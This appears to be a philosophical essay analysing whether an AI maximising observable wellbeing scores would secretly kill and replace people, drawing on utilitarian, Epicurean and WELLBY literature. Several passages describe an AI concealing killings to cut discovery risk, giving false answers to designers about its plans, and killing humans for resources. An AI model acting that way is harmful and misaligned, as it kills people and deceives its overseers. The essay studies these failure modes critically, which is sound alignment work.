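# Would an AI objective that scores wellbeing by observable effects approve of secretly replacing people?

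## The case of the replaced person and the terms needed to judge it

A welfare objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that ranks outcomes by how well people's lives go. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or wellbeing, or moral values. Gabriel argues that an AI that pursued people's wellbeing would at least not help them harm themselves, though its designers would still have to decide whose wellbeing counts.

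Some researchers now want to build the idea into working systems. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for research that makes human flourishing a technical target. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a formula. It defines aggregate flourishing as F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the flourishing of one member of the population and ωᵢ is the weight society gives that member. An AI would then maximise R = αΠ + βF, where Π stands for profit, engagement or output, and β approaches 1 as material abundance grows. Ruan and colleagues also require that no dimension of flourishing fall below an agreed threshold and that no group suffer an unacceptable loss, and they say that rights and duties should limit what the total can justify.

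If an AI did have such a score as its whole goal, though, it might painlessly kill someone and put a substitute in their place without anyone ever noticing. We call this quiet replacement. The score could stay the same or even rise. Most people would call the act murder, but it is surprisingly hard to say what a welfare objective would have to include to count it as a harm. The question involves some old disputes, starting with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's claim that death is nothing to the person who has died.

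### Ana, Carl and the three substitutes

Ana is 40 and would live to 80. Points measure how well a year goes for the person living it, and each of her years scores 7, so she has had 280 points and has another 280 ahead of her. Assume that her feelings, her reports about her life and its actual quality all score 7, so that any gap between them appears only after she is gone. One night an AI kills her painlessly in her sleep and puts a substitute in her place. Neither her husband Carl nor anyone else ever finds out.

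Secrecy removes fear, grief and public alarm, which are among the usual reasons against killing. Some philosophers thought these reasons were the main ones. Delon reports in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism (the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness), thought the main reason against murder was the terror it causes in other people. Without these reasons, any remaining objection has to concern Ana, the situation Carl is unknowingly in, or the act itself.

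Three different substitutes could take Ana's place.

| In Ana's place for 40 years | Conscious? | Feels, per year | Reports, per year | Total felt | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she lives | Yes | 7 | 7 | 280 | 280 |
| New person | Yes | 8 | 8 | 320 | 320 |
| Empty imitation | No | Nothing | 8 | 0 | 320 |
| Exact duplicate | Yes, with Ana's psychology | 7 | 7 | 280 | 280 |

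The new person is a different conscious woman who plays Ana's part flawlessly and enjoys life slightly more than Ana did. Nobody can object that the exchange reduces total happiness, since it increases it. Her wellbeing is deliberately set at 8, one point above Ana's. If it were 7, the totals would give no reason to prefer either outcome, either to someone who cares only about the amount of happiness or to someone who cares about Ana. At 8, the first has a reason to favour the exchange. Philosophers call this the problem of replaceability, the question of whether creating another individual with as good a life can make up for a killing, and they have argued about it mostly in the case of farm animals.

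The empty imitation behaves like a cheerful Ana and answers "8" on a survey, but it has no experiences. Feelings and reports agree in every other row of the table, so without this row, an objective that tracks what people feel would look the same as one that tracks what they say.

The exact duplicate has Ana's memories, character, attachments and plans. Feelings, reports and personality all stay the same, so any loss must concern Ana as a particular individual. Some would deny that there is any loss, because they think a person with all of Ana's psychology is Ana, or is as good as Ana for every purpose that matters. Of the three substitutes, only the duplicate tests that view.

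### What makes a life go well, and how anyone could tell

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which differ on which facts in Carl's house matter.

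Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and the totals in the table follow his method, with 7 for intensity and 40 years for duration. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something that never enters a person's experience could make that person's life better or worse. The standard reply is Robert Nozick's thought experiment, the experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real and none of them detectably false. Most people do not want to plug in, and they say they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. Hedonists answer that our attachment to reality may itself be a habit that brings us pleasure, and the encyclopedia's entry warns against dismissing them on the strength of this one example. Carl's situation resembles the machine in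 that his marriage feels to him just as it always did.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of wanting to have climbed Everest. Merely believing that you have climbed it is not enough. If Carl wants to spend his life with Ana, he stops getting what he wants on the night she dies, even if he remains content. Ana's own desires about her fifties and sixties also go unfulfilled. But some desires don't seem to count. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Taking it would give a person many more satisfied desires without improving their life. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have if fully informed.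 A deeper objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that we want things because we think they are good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good.

Objective list theorists hold that several goods, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. If knowledge and a real marriage are on the list, Carl may lose both without feeling any different. Critics find such lists elitist and ask what justifies including each item. Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family, perfectionism, which holds that flourishing consists in exercising human capacities excellently. They decline to choose among the four because in ordinary life the goods support one another. That is reasonable for ordinary life, but the quiet replacement case is designed so that some of these goods are present without the others.

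These theories concern what makes a life good, not how to measure it. A measure provides evidence about wellbeing, and that evidence can be wrong or can relate to a slightly different question. Gabriel notes that scientists cannot observe wellbeing directly, although researchers can collect data about what people think contributes to it. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly high-income countries that publishes guidelines for such surveys, distinguishes life evaluation (how satisfied people are with their lives), affect (how they feel) and eudaimonia (whether they find their lives worthwhile). It reports that close to 90% of its member states now collect life satisfaction data, so a designer would have this measure readily available.

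It is less clear which theory of wellbeing life satisfaction belongs to. The Happier Lives Institute matches momentary feeling to hedonism and life satisfaction to the theory that counts desires about one's life as a whole. It notes that a high income raises satisfaction more than it raises feeling. Laukkonen and colleagues, however, put life satisfaction under hedonism. An engineer who used a satisfaction survey in an AI's objective would therefore have chosen a measure before deciding what it is evidence of.

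Three simplified scores will represent the main options. A *state score* adds up how good people feel at each time, assuming someone could read feelings correctly. No instrument can do this, but the assumption lets us ask what would still be wrong if measurement were perfect. A *report score* adds up what people say about how their lives are going. A *relationship score* adds up how well people's relationships function or how highly people rate them. Ruan and colleagues give an idea of what could go into this score: self-rated relationship satisfaction, loneliness, the frequency and quality of human contact, and divorce rates.

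### Whose good counts, and over what stretch of time

A theory of wellbeing does not settle how to compare outcomes that contain different people. On an *impersonal* view, what matters is how much good there is, regardless of whose lives contain it. Delon calls this standpoint "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and observes that an outcome can be impersonally better without being better for anyone in particular. On an *individual-affecting* view, only what is better or worse for particular individuals counts. This view rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, that a bad act must be bad for someone.

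Individual-affecting views come in a narrow and a wide form. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, describes the narrow form as one that counts effects only on individuals who do or will exist whatever the agent chooses. That includes Ana but excludes the new person, who exists only because the AI made her, so on this view her 320 points are no reason to make her. The wide form allows a reason to create someone because her life would be good for her, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. McMahan accepts a reason of this kind but thinks it weaker than the reason to give an existing individual the same benefit.

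McMahan also concludes that whether a form of utilitarianism allows one person to replace another depends on whether its reasons are impersonal or narrowly individual-affecting, and not on its theory of wellbeing. A designer could therefore switch from pleasure to satisfied desires, or to a long list of goods, without changing the treatment of Ana.

Two philosophers have challenged the distinction between impersonal and individual-affecting views. G.E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate idea, because either the pleasure I get is good or my getting it is good, and "for me" adds nothing. If Moore was right, there is only the impersonal view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. More recently, Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*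 uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two. It argues that individual-affecting views either face problems like those of their impersonal rivals or are less concerned with persons than they appeared. Even without a split, anyone who counts only what happens to particular individuals needs a way to tell which individual is which, and the exact duplicate makes that hard.

*Lifetime welfare* is how well a person's whole life goes for that person, as opposed to how well things are going at a given moment. If Ana lives, her lifetime welfare is 560. If she is replaced, hers is 280 and the new person's is 320, so neither reaches 560, even though their total of 600 is higher. A yearly record of the household's welfare would show sevens followed by eights, but not when one life ended and another began.

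Philosophers disagree about whether lifetime welfare or welfare at a time is basic. Ben Bramble has argued that only lifetime welfare exists. Bradley rejects this in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, partly because we talk sensibly about lives that start badly and get better. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) recalls that Ronald Reagan asked American voters in 1980 whether they were better off than four years earlier, a question nobody could answer with only a theory of whole lives. Hedonists can easily define welfare at a time as the pleasure at that time. Desire theorists have more trouble. If a girl wants to be an astronaut and becomes one decades later, it is odd to say that this made her childhood go well, and also odd to say that it benefits the adult if she has long since stopped caring.

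Adding up wellbeing year by year is open to dispute. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that climbs from deprivation to success with a mirror-image life that declines. Both have the same total wellbeing, but most people think the climbing life is better, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, a bad decade of marriage is less of a loss if it leads to a good one than if it ends in divorce. Ana's wellbeing stays at 7, so her total involves no upward or downward trend. Velleman's point still partly applies, because a life cut off at 40 may leave efforts unrewarded that the next 40 years would have redeemed. The figure of 280 for those years is therefore a simplification.

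### Three verdicts on a replacement

An AI with a welfare objective has to compare the outcome in which Ana wakes up with the one in which a substitute does. Some objectives rank the replacement lower or forbid it. The others can lead to three different verdicts, which are easy to confuse.

An objective *cannot see* the replacement when the observations used to compute its score do not show it. A hidden fact is a fact about the world that the available observations do not settle, such as, in this case, that the woman at breakfast is not Ana. An objective is *indifferent* when the observations fully record the replacement and it still ranks the two outcomes equally. An objective *prefers* the replacement when it ranks that outcome higher. A system that maximises the score then has a reason to carry out the killing and to look for other people whose substitutes would score better.

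We can distinguish blindness from the other two by giving the score all the facts about that night and checking whether the ranking changes. If so, better evidence would have helped. Otherwise, no sensor or survey will protect Ana, and the designers have to change what the objective values.

An objective can be blind to the replacement and also score it higher. When the empty imitation answers the survey, the reported figure rises from 7 to 8, and nothing in the data shows that the respondent has been replaced. Even if the system that planned the killing has an accurate record that Ana is dead, that record will not affect how the two outcomes rank unless it is an input to the system's objective.

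## What scores based on states, reports and relationships say when nobody finds out

An AI with a welfare objective has to work from evidence about how people are doing. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system as a feedback loop that assesses people's wellbeing, acts on their surroundings, and assesses them again to find out whether the action helped. Since nobody can observe wellbeing directly, the system receives only survey answers, sensor readings and official records about Ana's household. Any score it computes can depend only on that data.

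### Equal observations get equal scores

Let o(w) be everything that surveys, sensors and records register in world w. Suppose the AI's score S applies some formula f to those observations, so that S(w) = f(o(w)). If two worlds produce the same observations, then o(w₁) = o(w₂), so S(w₁) = S(w₂) for every f. Reweighting the survey questions, adding a minimum threshold or training a neural network to interpret the answers can't make the score distinguish these worlds, because each of these only changes f.

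Ana's next 40 years might go three ways. In the first, she lives and her life improves, so that she feels and reports 8 a year instead of 7. In the second, the new person takes her place and also feels and reports 8. In the third, the empty imitation takes her place, reports 8 and feels nothing. The survey answers are identical, so a score that adds them up comes to 320 each time. An AI that maximises this score gains as much from swapping Ana for an imitation as from making her happier, and it will swap her if that is easier.

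Making the AI suspicious does not help. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that whoever answers "8" feels nothing. It would then estimate 40 years of such answers at 288 points of feeling instead of 320. But it has the same evidence in all three worlds, so it would make the same deduction in each, and the real Ana would lose as many points as the imitation.

The designers could collect more observations. A fingerprint reader or a DNA test would expose a crude substitute, so o would differ between the worlds. This works well against a substitute that already exists, but an AI that is still choosing one can pick a substitute that passes the tests. The same argument then applies to the longer list of observations. The designers could instead write an objective that refers to hidden facts themselves, such as whether Ana is alive, but that has its own difficulties.

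### Three scores for Ana's remaining 40 years

| In Ana's place for 40 years | State score | Report score | Relationship score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she lives | 280 | 280 | Level |
| New person | 320 | 320 | Level |
| Empty imitation | 0 | 320 | Level |
| Exact duplicate | 280 | 280 | Level |

The equal-observations argument doesn't apply to the state score, because we are assuming that someone can read feelings correctly. Its rankings therefore depend on what it counts, and better evidence would not change them. The new person scores 40 points above Ana, the duplicate scores the same as her, and the empty imitation scores 280 points below her. Perfect measurement of feelings would thus protect Ana from a substitute that feels nothing, but not from one that feels the same or better. Adding the fact that she is dead would not change these scores, because she died asleep, with no bad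 feeling to subtract.

The imitation and the new person both get a report score 40 points higher than Ana's, although only the new person has a life.

The relationship score stays level because Carl goes on rating his marriage as he always has. If the score also used the substitute's ratings, a cheerful substitute could raise it. Measures of behaviour do not help much either, since Carl and the substitute still eat together and do not divorce. Ruan and colleagues define relational wellbeing as both the perception and the actuality of good relationships. They warn that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while the person loses intimacy or support, and they recommend adding behavioural and contextual indicators. By their definition Carl has lost something, since his actual relationship with Ana is over, but the indicators would not detect the loss. If he falls ill, he still has someone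 to call, and a log of human contact would record every dinner with the imitation as time spent with a person.

Whether the relationship score is wrong depends on what the designers meant by Carl's rating. If they took it as evidence of how good his marriage is, they should correct the score when they learn about the replacement, but if they made the rating itself the goal, they have no reason to change it.

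The imitation gets a report score of 320 and a state score of 0, but this difference would probably vanish in a working system. No instrument measures feelings directly, so engineers would have to rely on signs of them, such as facial expression, tone of voice or heart rate. Laukkonen and colleagues want long-term studies to combine self-reported data on mood with observed data. Such signs seem more trustworthy than survey answers because people find them harder to fake, but they are evidence of feeling only because feelings usually cause them in human beings. The imitation laughs when Ana would have laughed, and a builder who can copy her conversation can presumably copy her pulse, so its readings would come out at 8, like its answers. A brain scan might expose the substitution by showing that there was no human brain, but it would not settle whether the imitation felt anything.

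### From a tie to a preference

A system that ranks two outcomes equally has no reason to go to the trouble of killing someone, as long as everything else is equal. In practice it won't be, because people and their substitutes will need different amounts of resources.

Under the formula from Ruan and colleagues, R = αΠ + βF, replacing Ana with an exact duplicate leaves flourishing, F, unchanged. If the duplicate needs less medical care, so that Π (profit or output) is 20 units higher, R rises by 20α, and the formula favors the duplicate for any positive α. The same paper also proposes Return on Flourishing, which divides the change in flourishing by the resources used: RoF = ΔF/C. If supporting Ana for 40 years takes 100 units of resources and produces 280 points of flourishing, compared with nobody living in her place, her return is 2.8 points per unit. A duplicate who needs only 80 units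 to produce the same 280 points has a return of 3.5.

An objective that counts only welfare, with no term for profit or cost, also favors the duplicate, though less directly. The 20 units the duplicate saves can be used to raise somebody else's wellbeing, which increases the total. A relationship score is the most vulnerable of the three to this problem because it produces a tie in every row of the table, so cost alone decides. The cheapest substitute would probably be the imitation, which needs no food or doctor.

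Ruan and colleagues say that this ratio, Return on Flourishing, is not ready to serve as an autonomous reward function. They would approve a project only if it met their thresholds and protections for groups, its result survived changes in the weights and measures, and no feasible alternative design did better. Such checks help if they draw on better information than the score does. Their indicators include preventable mortality, so a known killing would count against a project. But nobody registers Ana's death, so the mortality rate stays the same. They also require that rights and duties limit what the total can justify. That condition could still protect her, because it would constrain the AI's acts whatever the indicators showed.

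### What current proposals would measure

Giving AI a wellbeing target has had prominent supporters for some years. According to Van der Maden and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI, and Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of aligning AI to flourishing. Recent proposals are more specific about the measurements, and much of this work concerns chatbots.

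One of the simpler scores, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, grades only what the chatbot writes, so a model could do well on it without anyone's life improving. Hilliard and colleagues published it in 2025. As Ruan and colleagues describe it, the benchmark scored the answers of 28 models on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning and health, and combined the results with a geometric mean so that a high mark on one dimension could not hide a low mark on another.

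Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot providers offer an optional mode aimed at long-term wellbeing. Developers now train chatbots largely on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and a reply that pleases someone during a conversation may serve them badly later. The paper cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve. In the proposed mode, providers would contact users days or weeks later to ask about regret, clarity or progress towards goals, and would also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers could train on these answers where researchers had validated them. For example, they could prefer whole conversations that led to less regret, or train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from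 the first part of a conversation, so that the chatbot gets feedback sooner.

This is a report score with a delay. The delay is an improvement for its intended purpose because it catches flattery that people enjoy now and regret in a month. It changes nothing in Ana's case, because the substitute will also answer the follow-up survey. The proposal includes safeguards against other abuses. Training would explicitly limit manipulation, and users choose the mode and can overrule it, but they can't overrule what they don't know about.

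Other proposals count behaviour. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) offers a welfare metric for AI governance whose wellbeing component depends on hours of family time and rest. In words, the formula is

W = (family time ÷ its baseline)^μ × (rest time ÷ its baseline)^ν

where μ and ν express how strongly wellbeing responds to each. If both are 0.5, a tenth more family time raises W by about 5%. The paper justifies the choice with research linking time with family and leisure to life satisfaction. That link holds for families as they are, and a formula that keeps only the hours cannot register who Carl spends them with.

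Laukkonen and colleagues propose the broadest set of measures. Besides mood and loneliness, they want to track whether people gain autonomy, skill and resilience over the long term. These data are slow to collect, so they suggest quicker signs, such as whether people are better able to do a task alone after an AI has helped them with it. They also warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, because they think people should direct their own lives. Replacing Ana violates that principle. But the violation would not show up in the measurements, because the new person may be just as skilled and self-directed as Ana was.

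### Life satisfaction multiplied by years

Governments already use a unit that an AI could adopt unchanged. The OECD's *The WELLBY well being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines a WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, as a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The figures come from surveys. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which advises British officials on assessing policies, starts from the idea that wellbeing is about how people feel. It then reproduces four survey questions from the Office for National Statistics, and the first is about how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays. So the guidance defines something like a state score but measures a report score.

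HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* gives a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY so that wellbeing can be compared with money. In June 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that the government's latest update to its appraisal rules reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

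The economists Layard and Oparina (2021), in *Living long and living well*, turn the unit into a full objective. Social welfare is the sum of everyone's WELLBYs in all future years:

Σᵢ Σₜ WELLBYᵢₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ

Here i is the individual, t is the number of years ahead, and δ is a small discount for the uncertainty of the distant future. They recommend that governments rank spending policies by WELLBYs per dollar and fund them in that order until the budget runs out. As with Return on Flourishing, a cheaper source of the same points ranks higher.

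Without the discount, Ana's remaining years are worth 280 WELLBYs. If either the new person or the imitation fills in the surveys, the total is 320. At £13,000 each, the extra 40 look like a benefit of £520,000.

Layard and Oparina would not accept that figure if they knew what had happened. They assume that a dead person scores 0, so Ana's death is a loss of 280 WELLBYs, or £3.64 million at the Treasury's rate. They also assume that an assessment should ignore changes in the number of births. If that extends to people whom an AI creates as adults, the new person's 320 cannot make up for the loss. In general, they place a high value on preventing death, and argue that a rich country should be willing to pay up to about $750,000 to save one year of life.

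WELLBY accounting in this form therefore cannot detect quiet replacement, but it counts the killing as bad when the facts are included. This protection depends heavily on the assumption about births, which is a choice about how to treat new people and has nothing to do with how satisfied anyone is. An AI that simply added up the satisfaction of everyone alive would not have this protection.

### What secrecy does to the usual reasons against killing

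These calculations leave out the effects on everyone else, including the terror that Bentham considered the main reason against murder. Delon quotes Bentham's explanation that killing animals for food is different because they have none of our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery". Secrecy puts Ana's neighbours in much the same position, because they cannot dread something they don't know is happening.

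Carl does not grieve either, because he does not know that he has lost anyone. He still trusts his wife and the AI. That trust is now badly misplaced, but it feels the same to him and produces the same survey answers. The remaining worry is that one killing makes others more likely. People cannot imitate an act they have never heard of, though the AI may well do it again. If each replacement adds 40 points, the objective counts the repetition as a further gain.

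The only remaining reason not to replace someone is the risk that somebody finds out. Suppose discovery would lower the score by 1,000 points through fear, grief and lost trust, and let p be its probability. The expected gain from replacing Ana with the new person is 40 − 1,000p, which is positive whenever p is below 4%. At a risk of 1% the expected gain is 30 points, and at 5% there is an expected loss of 10. Replacing Ana with the exact duplicate brings no gain in wellbeing, so any risk of discovery makes the expected change negative. But if the duplicate saves resources worth 10 points, the AI would make that replacement too at any risk below 1%.

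Assuming a larger loss from discovery lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If discovery reduced the score by a million points, replacement would still score higher at any risk below 0.004%. The harm from discovery was supposed to count against the killing, but it also gives the AI a reason to put effort into concealing it. Cutting the risk from 5% to 3% turns an expected loss of 10 points into an expected gain of 10.

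A utilitarian can fairly answer that the AI would be following a policy, not making a single exception. If it replaced 100 people, each with an independent 1% risk of discovery, the chance that at least one replacement was discovered would be about 63%. One discovery might make everyone doubt everyone else. If that doubt lowered the total score by 10,000 points, the policy would have an expected net loss of about 2,340 points, even after counting the 4,000 points gained from the replacements. This is a good argument against a careless AI. But if an AI reduced the risk to 0.1% per person, the chance of any discovery would fall below 10%, and the policy would have an expected net gain of about 3,000 points.

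The Oxford philosopher R.M. Hare offered a defence that does not depend on accurate estimates of this kind. On his two-level view, the right act is the one with the best results, but people rarely achieve those results by calculating case by case. They do better if they learn firm moral rules and develop a character that keeps them from killing. Someone who calculates that a murder has only a 3% chance of discovery has very likely misjudged the risk or the benefit, and is probably someone who should not be making the calculation.

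Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, discusses this position as indirect act-utilitarianism and finds it inadequate as a defence. The position keeps the original test of rightness, so killing is still right if it would have the best results, whatever a well-trained person would do. The best dispositions may also differ between agents. It might be best for most people to be incapable of killing and for a head of state to be prepared to kill when the stakes are high enough. And if the view allows anyone to calculate in special cases, the most obvious ones are those with the most wellbeing at stake.

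The second of these objections matters for AI. Much of the case for rules over calculation rests on human weaknesses such as haste and self-interest, and it becomes less convincing as the one calculating gets better at it. Still, designers who cannot check an AI's estimates have a reason much like Hare's to give it a firm rule. Such a rule might well save Ana, but replacing her would still score higher on welfare, and the AI would have to follow the rule despite the score.

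### Killing and replacing everyone

A killing can avoid side effects if it is kept secret or if it leaves no survivors who could be frightened or grieve. Knutsson's paper is mainly about the second kind of case. It defends negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. Critics have objected since the 1950s that this view implies we should painlessly kill everyone if we could, because the dead do not suffer. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection. Under traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a greater sum of positive minus negative wellbeing.

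In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with new ones. The replacements might be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total future wellbeing would then be greater, perhaps only slightly. If no other option does better, the killing is right according to the theory. In a second version, Suboptimal Paradise, the present inhabitants do not suffer at all, and the conclusion is the same. Dale Jamieson described this sort of argument in 1984, but Knutsson found that philosophers had hardly mentioned it since, though they kept using the parallel argument against negative utilitarianism.

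In Suboptimal Earth, the whole population is in Ana's position. This would be acceptable under a state score that sums over whoever is alive. Something worse would be acceptable under a report score, because a planet of imitations that all answered "8" but felt nothing could get the highest score.

Knutsson claims to have shown that arguments about killing everyone give no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind, but not to have refuted traditional utilitarianism. He also holds the unusual view that positive wellbeing does not exist and that what we call pleasure is the absence of something bad, and this influences some of his judgements. Readers who disagree can still ask whether a small gain in total wellbeing could justify killing everybody.

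Some utilitarians are prepared to say that replacing people could be justified. One argument is that only experiences matter, regardless of who has them, so nothing of value is lost when better experiences replace worse ones. On this view, our horror at the idea is a product of evolution, which gave us strong feelings about killing because they were useful to our ancestors. This last step is weak, since evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, which these utilitarians do not distrust. The claim that it makes no difference who has the experiences is also close to the point in dispute. Knutsson mentions the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, including blissful robots, though Tännsjö may have had a peaceful and gradual change in mind. Knutsson responds that the killings we find easiest to defend,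 such as shooting an attacker or ending an injured animal's pain, prevent something bad. Creating extra happiness does not seem to him enough to justify killing.

It is hard to know how many utilitarians privately accept the conclusion, because under their theory they should say whatever has the best results, which could mean denying it. Likewise, if designers asked an AI with such a theory as its objective about its plans, it would give whatever answer had the best results, which could be a false one.

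Others reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice. Knutsson discusses several reasons, including that an agent that compromises with others usually achieves more of its own goals. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should also treat its decision as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do, and it would not want to learn that they wipe out populations whose values they do not share. Attempts could also fail disastrously. Knutsson considers AI one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction, and notes that it might go on to create many more sentient beings. An AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill us to take our resources or to stop us interfering. But if something went wrong, it could cause enormous suffering, and Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach would be best by utilitarian standards.

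He adds that some future agent might be confident enough to favor replacing people. This reply has the same weakness as the 4% threshold, because both make our safety depend on how well the agent can carry out its plan.

A more hopeful reply is that the AI wouldn't have to choose, because the best outcome would include both the existing people and the happier newcomers. If an AI could support both Ana and the new person for 40 years, the state score would be 280 plus 320, or 600, and killing Ana would lower it by 280. A civilisation that could settle billions of galaxies would also seem to give up almost nothing by leaving one of them to the people alive today.

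As practical advice this is hard to fault, and people who are only partly utilitarian can accept it. They may think that existing people have a claim to be left some room, or that it would be reckless to stake everything on one moral theory. A strict maximiser has neither reason. It would still compare what the last galaxy could produce with and without us, and even a tiny loss would count against keeping us. Ana is at greater risk because resources on Earth are scarce. Once an AI cannot support everyone it could create, she is safe only as long as no other use of her food, housing and medical care would yield more than 7 points a year. Beings designed to turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do could easily exceed that.

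## The Epicurean argument that a painless death harms nobody

Utilitarians who would accept Ana's replacement usually think that a larger gain makes up for her death. Epicurus denied in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is bad for the person who dies, so in his view there would be no loss to Ana to make up for. He wrote the letter as advice on living calmly, arguing that if being dead will not trouble us when it comes, there is no point in dreading it beforehand.

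### The premises

The argument takes up only a few lines. Epicurus says that "good and evil imply awareness, and death is the privation of all awareness". While we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) supplies the missing steps, roughly as follows:

1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
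2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it causes that person to have such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes the dead person to have none.
4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who is dead.

The conclusion is about being dead. Dying can still be bad if it hurts, but Ana slept through hers.

The third premise is hard to attack. Even if people go on existing for a while as corpses, as a few philosophers think, a corpse has no experiences. The first premise is more doubtful. Anyone who thinks unfulfilled desires are bad for us, whether or not we feel them, will reject it. A designer who has chosen a state score can't make that objection, because a state score also counts only feelings.

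The second premise is the weak point, even for a hedonist. An anaesthetic gives a patient no pleasure during surgery, but it benefits her because it prevents pain. If someone slips her the same drug before a party she would have loved, it is bad for her because it prevents pleasure. The encyclopedia credits this point to Nagel's *Death* (1970), the essay that began the modern debate. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, concludes that Epicurus misunderstood the implications of hedonism, which implies that death normally harms us.

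Nagel's best-known example is an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. A custodian meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most of us still think something terrible has happened to him, and we can explain why only by comparing him with the man he was and could have remained. If his contentment were worth 8 points a year and his old life 7, a state score would record the injury as an improvement.

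*How to Be Dead and Not Care* (Rosenbaum, 1986) revises the argument to handle such cases. In the revised version, something is bad for a person only if she can experience it at some point. A terrible performance of Mozart, for instance, cannot be bad for someone who has never been able to hear. The drugged patient is no longer a counterexample, because she wakes up and can find out what she missed. Being dead begins only after all possibility of experience has ended, so on this view it cannot be bad for the person who died.

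The Mozart example supports less than Rosenbaum needs. It shows that an awful noise cannot hurt a deaf person. But a deaf person also misses good performances, and that is a large part of what people think is bad about deafness. Rosenbaum could answer that a deaf person is at least alive to miss them, but then the argument depends on whether anyone is left to be worse off.

### What a state score shares with Epicurus

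Let hᵢ(t) be how good person i feels in year t. A state score adds these figures over all years and everyone alive in them:

S = Σₜ Σᵢ hᵢ(t)

Once Ana is dead, this sum has no term for her and no separate entry for her painless death, which so far matches Epicurus. But an AI uses the score to compare outcomes, and missing happiness lowers the total just as much as pain does, so the second premise has no counterpart in the score.

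| What happens tonight | Change in state score | Harm to Ana, on the Epicurean view |
|---|---|---|
| Ana dies and nobody takes her place | −280 | None |
| An empty imitation takes her place | −280 | None |
| An exact duplicate takes her place | 0 | None |
| The new person takes her place | +40 | None |

These figures leave out Carl, whose grief would lower the first one further. If Ana dies and nobody replaces her, the score falls, but an Epicurean thinks the missing years are no loss to her. If someone with feelings as good as hers replaces her, the score shows no loss either, but only because anyone's happiness can make up for the missing years. Proving Epicurus wrong would therefore change the whole right-hand column but not the middle one.

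If the designers averaged people's feelings instead of adding them, the score would be closer to Epicurus's view. If Ana's score and the population's average were both 7, she could die without being replaced and the average would still be 7.

The Epicurean argument and a state score also give different results for lives that are going badly. *Is it Possible to Be Better Off Dead?* defends the Epicurean argument and accepts that if death cannot harm us because we are not there, it cannot benefit us either, even at the end of a long and painful illness. But if someone faces ten years at −3, a painless death raises a state score by 30.

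Epicurus would probably have objected to multiplying 7 by 40. The letter defines pleasure as freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the mind, and it compares a life to a meal, where a sensible person wants the most pleasant food and not simply the most food. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, admits that there seems to be a tension, because if pleasure is good, a death that takes away enjoyable years looks bad. Voorhoeve's solution is an Epicurean account of pleasure and of what makes a life complete. If further years add nothing to a complete life, we can explain why losing them is harmless without the second premise. Building that idea into an AI would be risky, because if Ana's life were already complete at 40, the AI would have no reason based on her wellbeing to keep her alive, whether or not anyone replaced her.

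### When would Ana be worse off?

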